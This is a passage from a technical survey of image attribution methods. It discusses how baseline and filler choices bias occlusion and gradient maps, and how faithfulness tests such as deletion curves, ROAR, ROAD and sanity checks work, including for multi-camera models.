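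Ancona and colleagues partly justify using zero as the replacement value. If a network has no additive constants and its activation functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input produces an output of zero, and the output is often close to zero in other networks too. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, object that the choice is still arbitrary when the network has such constants or when the method hides only part of the image, as occlusion does.

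### How the fillers differ

| Filler | What survives | False evidence | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | Nothing inside the region | A flat shape with sharp edges | None |
| Mean colour of the dataset | Nothing inside the region | A flat shape, usually greyish | One average over the training images |
| Average training image | The typical layout, if the images line up | Faint traces of common objects | One average over the training images |
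| Local mean | The region's average colour | A flat patch, often with weaker edges | Almost none |
| Blur | Large shapes and colours | An area out of focus | Almost none |
| Random noise | Nothing inside the region | Strong fine texture | Several draws, each with its own pass |
| Patch from another image | Nothing, unless the two scenes are alike | Objects from the other scene | Several draws, each with its own pass |
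| Generated infill | Whatever the surroundings imply | Invented objects or surfaces | One run of a generative model per region |
| Dropped tokens | The position of the gap | An input shorter than in training | None, but needs access to the model |

HiPe fills each hidden window with the local mean. A window over clear sky barely changes colour, so the fill adds little false evidence. However, a window entirely inside an evenly coloured object also changes almost nothing. If the black cat fills a quarter of one of HiPe's first windows, the mean is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the cat disappears into a light grey patch. Later windows that fit inside the cat replace black with black. The finer levels can therefore add detail at the cat's outline but not in its interior, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model uses only outlines.

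Cooper and colleagues report that filling hidden regions with the local mean scored about 1% better on the pointing game than using zero or a Gaussian blur. HiPe did slightly worse when they gave the masks soft edges, as RISE does. These differences are too small to show which option is best.

h-Shap uses the average training image. Ideally, one would fill the hidden part with many samples R of what might plausibly be there, given the visible part X_C, and average the outputs:

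E[f(X_C, R) | X_C]

h-Shap replaces this with a single pass on the average content, f(X_C, E[R]). Teneggi and colleagues state that the two are equal if the model is linear and the features are independent. Independence means that the visible part gives no information about the hidden part, so the same average will do for every image. Linearity makes the output for the average equal to the average of the outputs. To see how a non-linear model breaks this, suppose that a hidden pixel r is black or white equally often and the output is its distance from mid-grey, |r − 0.5|. Every sample gives 0.5, but the average pixel gives 0.

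Teneggi and colleagues argue that independence holds approximately if the regions are at least as large as the object sought, since one blood cell barely affects distant parts of the image. They admit that their networks are far from linear, and rely instead on h-Shap's main assumption, that the output is high whenever any relevant piece is visible. Under that assumption, adding a region can raise the score only if that region is relevant. The argument also requires an average image with nothing relevant in it. A fixed camera above a robot's table might violate that condition, because if the cup usually stands in the same place, the average image shows a faint cup there.

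Blurring works only if it is strong enough for the object. A blur that erases a ten-pixel traffic light may leave a bus recognizable, so blurring the bus would appear to have little effect. A coarse-to-fine search should therefore blur larger windows more strongly. Sturmfels and colleagues add that blurring favours fine detail, because it hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours.

Random noise and patches from other images can match the original by chance, so one should average over several draws. Ten draws would raise HiPe's estimated 286 passes per photograph to 2,860. The equivalent for gradient methods is expected gradients, which repeatedly picks a random training image as the baseline and a random point on the path, then averages the results. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticizes this method for often overstating the importance of irrelevant background.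 One likely reason is that a random training image differs from the input almost everywhere, so few background pixels get a difference of zero.

Generated infill looks more natural, but it is slow. Ancona and colleagues say that a 2017 method by Zintgraf and others, which averages over plausible contents for each patch, can take hours for a single image and improves only marginally on a fixed baseline. *GANMEX*, which uses a generative network to produce baselines, is more critical of fixed ones and warns that a uniform colour can dramatically affect the validity of an attribution. But a generator can also restore the evidence it was supposed to remove. For example, if a steering wheel and a car door are visible, it may well fill in a car seat.

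### Testing baselines for integrated gradients

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that the network Inception V4 had classified correctly. They used integrated gradients with blurred, random and maximum-distance baselines, and expected gradients with training images. They then replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the mean or a blurred version, and recorded how quickly the score for the correct class fell.

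Baselines drawn from training images or uniform random noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring, which suggests a baseline can gain an advantage from resembling the test. When Sturmfels and colleagues instead removed a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random maps. They named no overall winner. They used 500 samples for each method, but random baselines need more samples to converge than fixed ones, so the comparison may understate how well the random baselines perform.

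### Bias from missing regions

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the filler rather than by the loss of content. They progressively hid patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they left the patches out of the input. This is possible because a vision transformer converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, and can run with some tokens missing.

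When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50 predicted a few classes more often, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These are reasonable predictions for a pattern of black squares, but they are unrelated to the remaining pixels. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and otherwise tended to predict a related class.

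The same bias affected attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours and compared the patches it ranked most important for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed barely more than random maps. For ViT-S, they agreed perfectly by construction, because dropping tokens involves no filler colour. This agreement doesn't show that the maps are correct.

Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out greatly reduced the problem. But the retraining took about 20 hours on four graphics cards, and a map of the retrained network does not explain the original one.

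Dropping tokens has limits too. The hidden regions must line up with the transformer's patches. HiPe's smallest windows, at 14 pixels, do not line up with 16-pixel patches, but a grid of 32-pixel cells would. Some transformers, such as Swin, also need a complete grid of patches. A transformer trained only on 196-token inputs may also change its output simply because the input is shorter, regardless of what content is missing.

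*DECAF* (You, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish lasting effects from those that occur only while part of an image is hidden. The method takes two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background, and gradually reveals both in the same way. The difference between their scores is r(t) at stage t and d when both images are fully visible. If d is close to zero, the change has no real effect on the model's final output, and DECAF classes every intermediate difference as fragility. Otherwise, it counts differences with the same sign as d as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction.

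One study applied this test to 72 models, using photographs with swapped backgrounds. Changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. The size of a response to a partly hidden image is therefore a poor guide to what matters in the complete image. According to the study, unnatural images are only one of several possible causes of fragility. With nine stages, the test takes 18 forward passes for each change, so it could be used to check a few regions at the end of a search but hardly all of them.

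### Early errors in a coarse-to-fine search

The amount of filler differs greatly between search methods. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, HiPe's first windows cover about 6% of the area, and RISE hides about half. When h-Shap divides a 28-pixel square, it hides at least 98% of the image. Greedy search starts by showing one region at a time, so with 50 regions it also hides about 98%. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that h-Shap and greedy search are far more exposed to missingness bias than HiPe, at least on convolutional networks. HiPe may also benefit from hiding a single rectangle. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests that scattered holes can disrupt a model's predictions more than orderly removal, because the pattern of holes adds information.

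The risk for HiPe is mainly in its first level, where the windows are 16 times the area of the last ones. Suppose the target is "pedestrian", and hiding the pedestrian lowers the score by 0.10. A grey rectangle in the bright sky looks like a road sign and lowers the score by 0.25, although the sky itself does not matter. HiPe adds up the drops from four windows for each interior cell, so the sky reaches 1.0 and the pedestrian 0.4. The threshold is 0.5, so HiPe discards the pedestrian.

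HiPe cannot correct this error later. It only adds to its map, so the highest and lowest scores can't fall, and neither can the threshold halfway between them. The pedestrian's score stays at 0.4 unless a neighbouring region clears the threshold and adds an overlapping window. The smaller windows may show that the sky has no effect, but only after the search has used its passes there. With the local mean, the patch of sky would stay sky-coloured, the threshold would be 0.2, and the pedestrian would clear it.

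A false drop in the score does less harm when it is the same everywhere than when it depends on where the filler lands, as with a grey patch that stands out against the sky but blends into the road. If the filler's sharp edges lowered the score by 0.05 in every window, every interior cell would gain 0.2. A threshold set by interior cells would rise by the same amount, so HiPe would make the same choices among those cells.

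h-Shap can also fail at the first level. If the average image confuses the model so much that the score stays near zero for every combination of quadrants, all the values are near zero and the search may end at once.

### Fillers for several cameras

With several views, one can replace a whole image as well as a region. Blanking an image and leaving it out can change the score in opposite directions. Suppose a model averages the predictions from two cameras, 0.9 and 0.7, for a score of 0.8, and returns 0.1 for a blank image. Blanking the second camera's image lowers the score by 0.3, to ½(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5. Leaving that camera's prediction out of the average raises the score by 0.1, to 0.9. Blanking shows what would happen if the camera failed undetected, while leaving the prediction out shows how the model would do without that camera.

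Some multi-view models can naturally omit a view. DETR3D averages features only over the images in which a point is visible, so dropping one of two cameras that see an object resembles the ordinary case in which only one camera sees it. Su and colleagues' network can leave out a view before taking the maximum over the views, and a transformer can drop all the tokens from one camera.

Shi and colleagues did something similar with π0.5, which receives its camera images as tokens. They prevented the parts of the model that produce the robot's actions from attending to the image tokens, without changing the pixels. Average success fell by 95.9 percentage points. Blocking the tokens of the written instruction in the same way reduced success by only 1.3 points, which suggests that the intervention itself does little damage. But blocking all text tokens reduced success on one group of tasks from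 93.5% to 39.0%. The other text tokens only mark the start and end of the instruction, so blocking tokens may disturb a model even when they carry almost no content.

An image from another moment avoids unnatural colours and edges, and each view looks realistic on its own. But as with a black baseline, a region that already matches its replacement gets no credit. If a fixed camera shows a parked car both now and a second ago, swapping the images changes nothing. Where the scene has changed, the views contradict each other. For example, the scene camera may show the gripper above the cup while the old wrist image shows it half a metre away.

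Infill can make the camera views contradict each other more strongly than a grey patch does. A patch only hides the cup in camera A, whereas infill shows a convincing empty table, which is evidence that there is no cup. In the earlier example, hiding the cup in A lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.86. With infill, the conflict between A and B might lower it to 0.60. A search would then keep the cup region, but the drop of 0.30 would mostly measure the model's response to conflicting images.

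Consistent infill needs matched regions in all the views, along with matching shadows and reflections. A simulator is the cleanest solution because it can remove the cup and re-render every camera image. With recorded images, one would have to edit every view, and small differences between the edits could create new contradictions between the views.

The average image and the mean colour also need to be calculated separately for each camera. A wrist image filled by the gripper and table may be much darker than an image of the whole room, so one shared colour could blend into the wrist image but stand out in the room image. The map would then exaggerate the room camera's importance.

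The choice of filler can change which region appears more important to a multi-view model. In Shi and colleagues' masking tests, described earlier, hiding the background reduced π0.5's success more than hiding the gripper did when the filler was black, but hiding the gripper reduced it more when the filler was a mosaic.

### Which methods depend on a baseline

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM need no baseline image, which is an advantage when there is no good reason to choose a particular filler. But a plain gradient can understate a pixel's importance when the model's output saturates.

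Gradient times input has a built-in baseline of zero, as Ancona and colleagues point out, although it appears to need no baseline. Its results therefore depend on how the software scales the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a black pixel has the value 0 and gets a score of zero. If it runs from −1 to 1, the same pixel has the value −1 and can get a large score with the same model.

Integrated gradients need an explicit baseline, and occlusion needs a filler unless the model can drop the region. Neither has a general advantage here. Occlusion creates sharp borders, and if it hides an object in only one view, the views contradict each other. Integrated gradients with a black baseline darken all the images evenly, so the cup fades from both views together, but the model may never have seen such dark images in training. If the baseline is another photograph, the images between the baseline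 and the input look like double exposures.

### Repeating the search with several fillers

A user who cannot justify one filler can test several and report how far the results agree. Running HiPe three times takes about 860 passes for a typical photograph. It is safer to combine the runs at the first level, before the search discards anything:

1. Choose fillers that fail in different ways, such as the local mean, a strong blur, and a flat colour far from that of the object.
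2. Test all the first-level windows with each filler. With three fillers, this takes 147 passes for one image and 882 for six.
3. Calculate a threshold for each filler, and keep every region that passes at least one of them.
4. Continue the search in those regions with all the fillers, and draw a separate map for each.
5. Report how much the highest-ranked regions overlap.

For the last step, one can use the measure that Jain and colleagues applied to their eight colours, which divides the number of regions that two lists share by the number that appear in either. If two lists of five windows have three in common, the agreement is 3/7, or 0.43. Two random lists of five from 49 windows would average about 0.06. With several cameras, one should also calculate the agreement within each view, since high agreement in one view can hide disagreement in another.

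A control region helps in interpreting the size of the drops. In a driving image, this could be a patch of the car's own bonnet, which should not affect the detection of a distant pedestrian. If hiding the patch lowers the score by 0.08, a drop of 0.10 from hiding another region is weak evidence that the other region matters. The control should be as large as the windows being tested, and several controls in areas of different colour and texture are better than one.

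If a region ranks high with only one filler, the user should look at the altered images before drawing conclusions. A grey patch in the sky may resemble a sign, or a flat colour may match the object. Agreement between fillers is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a ranking, because a region can rank low with every filler when the same evidence is visible elsewhere, such as a cup that another camera still shows.

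## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Repeating a search with several fillers shows how stable a map is, but a stable map can still be wrong. Nobody knows which pixels the output of a large network depends on, so researchers test maps indirectly. Most use the deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues, which measure how the target score changes as regions disappear or reappear in order of attributed importance.

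### A deletion curve in five steps

Suppose an image consists of five regions of equal area and has a target score of 0.90. A map ranks the regions from A (most important) to E. Covering them with grey in that order, without restoring any, gives these scores:

| Hidden regions | None | A | A, B | A to C | A to D | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

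Each step takes up a fifth of the horizontal axis. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

0.2 × (0.90/2 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05/2) = 0.315

Suppose another map ranks B above A, and hiding B alone lowers the score only to 0.80. The remaining points stay the same, so the area rises by 0.2 × 0.30 to 0.375. The original map does better on this test because its area is smaller.

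The result also depends on how the area is calculated. Gu and colleagues' formula multiplies each region's share of the image by the target score at the end of its step. For this deletion curve, it gives 0.23 instead of 0.315. The gap shrinks as the number of steps grows, but it is still almost 0.01 with 50 steps.

### When the test repeats the method

The first step of a deletion curve is an ordinary occlusion, which hides the top-ranked region and records the drop f(x) − f(x′). An occlusion method that uses the same regions and filler has already measured this drop for every region and ranked the largest first, so no other ranking can do better at this step. Greedy search and h-Shap have a similar advantage in insertion tests because they measure the score with only a few regions visible. Gradient methods have no such advantage in either test.

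Using the same filler in the method and the test can also conceal errors. In an earlier example, hiding a pedestrian lowered the score by 0.10, while a grey rectangle in the sky looked like a road sign and lowered it by 0.25. Suppose the image has five equal regions, and two maps differ only in whether they rank the pedestrian or the sky first. If the test also fills with grey, the map that wrongly ranks the sky first scores better by 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.03. If the test fills with the local mean, which leaves the sky unchanged, the correct map scores better by 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02.

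The DECAF benchmarks suggest how large this advantage can be. On ImageNet, the test deleted one of 16 patches at a time and compared the resulting patch ranking with each method's. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, the test replaced body parts instead. The table shows rank correlations averaged over three networks. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled combinations of patches or parts.

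| Method | ImageNet, patches deleted | FunnyBirds, parts replaced |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.447 | 0.299 |
| DECAF, nine stages | 0.379 | 0.406 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.242 | 0.271 |
| RISE | 0.179 | 0.302 |

KernelSHAP used the same kind of patch deletion as the ImageNet test, which is why You lists it separately. It came first on that test but fell well behind DECAF on FunnyBirds. The two tests also use different images, so the shared deletion method may not explain the whole change. RISE and integrated gradients swap places between the two tests, so a single benchmark is weak evidence about how occlusion compares with gradients.

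### Retraining after removal

Hiding regions also makes an image unfamiliar to the network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on images altered the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information therefore remained, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

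Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), avoids this problem as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each copy and average their test accuracy.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels. A good map should cause a steeper fall.

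Hooker and colleagues first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made the ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the four informative ones were left.

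On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking, and none beat a simple edge filter, which doesn't use the model. Guided Backprop is a variant of the plain gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network. Averaging the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image did not help, but averaging the squared maps, or taking the variance of the maps, improved the results greatly.

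ROAR needs 25 trained networks for each method and dataset. Producing the maps can also take a lot of computation. At HiPe's estimated 286 passes per photograph, ranking the pixels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 366 million forward passes. Hooker and colleagues tested only methods that use gradients.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. *GANMEX* points out that it measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset rather than those of a particular model. With several views, a network retrained on images with the cup removed from camera A can learn to find it in camera B, so accuracy may hardly fall even if the original network relied on A alone. Retraining is better suited to testing which training data a model learned from. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for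 Vision Models*, map the regions of training images that influenced a later prediction, and check their maps by masking those regions and training again.

### Filling the holes less visibly

The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A correct map removes the object, but a retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy then stays high, and ROAR gives the correct map a bad score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

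An alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours each have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot easily recognize the filled pixels.

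This made the test more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filler, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Rankings made without retraining were also similar to those made with it, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. Skipping retraining cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

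*H-Sets* (2026) used ROAD instead of deletion because deletion creates artefacts, and instead of ROAR because ROAR takes more compute. It tested only the removal of the most important pixels first, on the grounds that removing the least important first gives the same results, but a correlation of 0.58 is too low to support that claim.

ROAR and ROAD also seem to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that smoothing its own method's maps brought them level with the best competitors. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raised a more general objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They found that blurring a finished map often improved its ROAR score on three datasets, although blurring cannot add information about the model, and they saw the same pattern with ROAD.

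A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, with a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10. Removing the scattered pixels in a speckled map leaves neighbours that show almost the same content. Removing a compact block removes more information, whether or not the model used that information. Region searches produce compact blocks, so they may gain an unfair advantage over pixel gradients here too.

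### Randomizing the weights

A map that shows what a model has learned should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

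| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes clearly |
| Grad-CAM | Changes clearly |
| Guided Backprop | Almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none |
| Gradient times input | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that neither Guided Backprop nor Guided Grad-CAM is suitable for finding faults in a model. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which also looks plausible but doesn't depend on the network.

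Gradient times input and integrated gradients produce maps that look similar after the network's weights are randomized, because both methods multiply by the image. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, and bright pixels tend to score high in absolute value, so the outline of a bird, for example, stays visible. Many published maps show only absolute values, which hides changes in sign.

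Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute how much the test proves, arguing that its outcome depends on the images used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a map may correctly highlight the digit for a trained network and also highlight it for a random one. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, the Guided Backprop maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld show this with example maps rather than a score over many images, but even a few examples refute the claim that Guided Backprop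 never depends on the model.

Other researchers have used the test more widely. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that randomizing the weights changes the output of every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to detectors.

Occlusion methods pass the randomization test almost automatically, because they depend only on the model's outputs, which random weights change completely. Teneggi and colleagues randomized the weights of a small network and found that the maps broke down, as they should, for every method they compared, including h-Shap. The false road sign in the sky would also pass, because a random network would not mistake a grey patch for a sign. The test can therefore identify a method that ignores the model but can't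 rank the methods that pass.

### Tasks with known answers

Yona and Greenfeld's tasks also test accuracy directly, because a network can solve them only by using one particular object. Teneggi and colleagues' pictures of crosses work the same way, as does the artificial model that Rashid and colleagues used to test ShapBPT. These tests don't need a removal curve, so they avoid its circularity. But simple artificial scenes contain few of the interactions that cause real searches to fail.

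A similar test for several cameras is easy to design. Suppose a simulator places a coloured marker where only camera B can see it, and the marker alone determines the label. A network that labels new scenes almost perfectly must use the marker in camera B's image, so an attribution map that highlights camera A's image is wrong.

If both cameras show the marker, high accuracy no longer shows which view the network uses, because it could rely on A, on B or on both. Finding out requires hiding the marker in A, in B and in both, which is again an occlusion test. A designer can avoid this by training separate networks, some with the marker always missing from A and others with it always missing from B, but then no network is trained on redundant views. Tests with known answers are therefore weakest when the views are redundant, which is when such tests are most needed for multi-view attribution.

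### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

A deletion curve can drop because the deletion removed something the model used, or because the model handles partly hidden images poorly. DECAF, introduced earlier, is meant to separate these cases by comparing the differences between two partly revealed images with their final difference d.

Suppose one pair's scores differ by 0.30, −0.20 and 0.40 over three stages, so d = 0.40. Another pair's scores differ by 0.50, 0.39 and 0.01, so d = 0.01. The average response size is 0.30 for both pairs. For the first pair, DECAF counts 0.70/3 = 0.23 as evidence and 0.20/3 = 0.07 as contradiction. For the second, it counts the whole 0.30 as fragility because d is below the threshold of 0.02, so the change hardly matters once the image is complete.

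Two experiments tested these categories against behaviour measured in other ways. In the first, wall colour predicted object shape during training, so a network could learn either cue. Reversing this link at test time showed which cue it had learned. Across 52 training checkpoints, the evidence for the wall minus the evidence for the shape had a correlation of 0.936 with the loss of accuracy. In the second, contradiction had a correlation of 0.961 with how often a change of context made networks swap two labels, while the total response had almost no correlation with it (−0.036).

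A test on photographs compared 8,289 pairs of cases with almost equal total responses. In 96.4% of cases, the largest of the three components matched a behaviour that the network showed. The total response, which cannot distinguish the three components, did so in 35.0%.

A simpler measurement sometimes did better. For detecting whether a network relied on the background, the final difference alone scored 0.960, evidence 0.930 and the total response 0.900 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). You notes that this is expected, since the test defined reliance by a change in the final prediction. The result suggests that anyone checking a map could take an easy precaution by replacing the highest-ranked object with a realistic alternative and seeing whether the output for the complete image changes at all.

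### Agreement with people

Overlap scores and the pointing game compare a map with labels people drew. Stefani and colleagues instead compared maps with eye-tracking data, for photographs of birds and faces and for chest X-rays. Their models included a convolutional network, a vision transformer and one based on Mamba, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence. None was trained on the gaze data.

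The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In a four-pixel image, for example, the model's map might be (0.26, 0.24, 0.26, 0.24) and the human one (0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24). A chi-square similarity, one of the measures in the study, gives 0.998 out of 1 because both maps are almost uniform, but the Pearson correlation is zero because their peaks are unrelated. On medical images, the Mamba model's maps likewise had near-perfect overlap with the human ones and almost no correlation.

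Neither number measures faithfulness. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a scanner mark in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map highlights that corner, even though a radiologist wouldn't look there for pneumonia.

### Coarse-to-fine search against gradients

Direct comparisons so far have given mixed results. HiPe did at least as well as Grad-CAM on insertion but worse on deletion. ShapBPT led on a vision transformer and, less consistently, on ResNet50. ReX beat Grad-CAM on insertion. Greedy search scored far higher than a plain gradient on insertion and slightly lower on μ-fidelity. All these tests hide or reveal regions, as the searches do, so the searches would probably have an advantage even if their maps were no more faithful.

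In the ROAR results in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation both did well, although Grad-CAM uses gradients inside the network and Extremal Perturbation searches for a mask. This suggests that the difference between these two approaches doesn't determine how well a method scores. Integrated gradients did worse, since removing the pixels it ranked highest did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. The bias towards smooth maps may explain part of this gap.

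*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, found that integrated gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the curve then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, in which small, carefully placed changes disrupt a network's output. Occlusion did not have this problem. Reporting only the area under the curve would not show this difference.

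Many of the reported gaps are only one or two hundredths, which is too small to show which method is better. Suppose the deletion scores of individual images have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 1,000 images, each method's mean has a standard error of 0.008, and the difference between two independent means has a standard error of 0.011, so a gap of 0.02 is within the 95% margin of error. Testing both methods on the same images and analysing the differences image by image would reduce this error, but few papers report doing this.

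The test's settings affect the score even more than sampling does. For RISE on ImageNet with ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion score of 0.108, while *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives 0.411 ± 0.033, and 0.256 with its modified version of the score. According to *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020), filling each region with its own mean hides less from a model than filling it with a single colour, and the difference grows as the regions get smaller. Changing the filler or region size can therefore easily shift scores by more than a lead of 0.02.

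On this evidence, coarse-to-fine search is not generally more faithful than gradient methods. The case against using pixel-level gradients alone is stronger, since they did badly in ROAR, but Grad-CAM did not share this weakness. Neither Hooker and colleagues nor Rong and colleagues tested HiPe.

### What a multi-view test needs

A test for several cameras should rank the regions of all views together. In the cup example, hiding the cup lowers the detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.86 in camera A alone, to 0.88 in B alone and to 0.10 in both. Suppose that hiding the label in A lowers it by a further 0.10 in every case. If these are the only three regions, a joint deletion test gives:

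| Ranking | Score after one, two and three steps | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Single occlusions: label, cup in A, cup in B | 0.80, 0.76, 0 | 0.67 |
| Shapley values: cup in A, cup in B, label | 0.86, 0.10, 0 | 0.47 |

The Shapley ranking does clearly better because it puts both copies of the cup early in the deletion order. But if the test deletes regions only in A, the scores are 0.80 and 0.76 for the first ranking and 0.86 and 0.76 for the second. The areas are then 0.815 and 0.845, so the first ranking does better even though it ranks the cup too low.

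The test should delete matching regions together as well as one at a time. A map that gives the cup a low score in both images may predict the small drop from deleting it in either image well, but it fails to predict the drop of 0.80 from deleting it in both.

Every curve needs a control that hides random regions of the same total area. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masking to a deletion test because unnatural images lower the score even when the hidden pixels are unimportant. If hiding the top-ranked tenth of the image area lowers the score by 0.30 and hiding a random tenth lowers it by 0.25, only 0.05 is due to the ranking. The random regions should have the same shapes and lie in the same views as the ranked ones. If the ranked test hides an object in two views, the control should hide the same randomly chosen part of the scene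 in both.

Equal area is harder to define when the same object appears at very different sizes in different views. A cup may fill half of the wrist camera's image and 1% of the scene camera's. If the horizontal axis counts pixels, hiding the cup in the wrist image takes up 50 times as much of the axis as hiding it in the scene image, and a ranking can improve its score just by putting small regions first. Plotting a second curve with one equal step per region would reveal this.

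The test should include at least one filler that none of the compared methods uses, and each method should get the same number of forward passes. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares methods across several settings instead of one. For multi-camera models, these settings could include scenes where the views overlap a lot, a little and not at all. The nuScenes test by Beemelmanns and colleagues used random maps as a control but did not match regions between views.

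For a robot policy, the test should include the outcome of the whole task, as Kim and Park's did, not only the next movement. But success is a yes-or-no result, so measuring it takes many runs. Distinguishing success rates of 50% and 55%, with a margin of five points at 95% confidence, takes about 770 runs for each. A five-step curve for one map and its random control would take about 7,700 runs. Starting the map's runs and the control's runs from the same positions reduces the number, as does testing only one or two steps, such as removing the highest-ranked object from every view.
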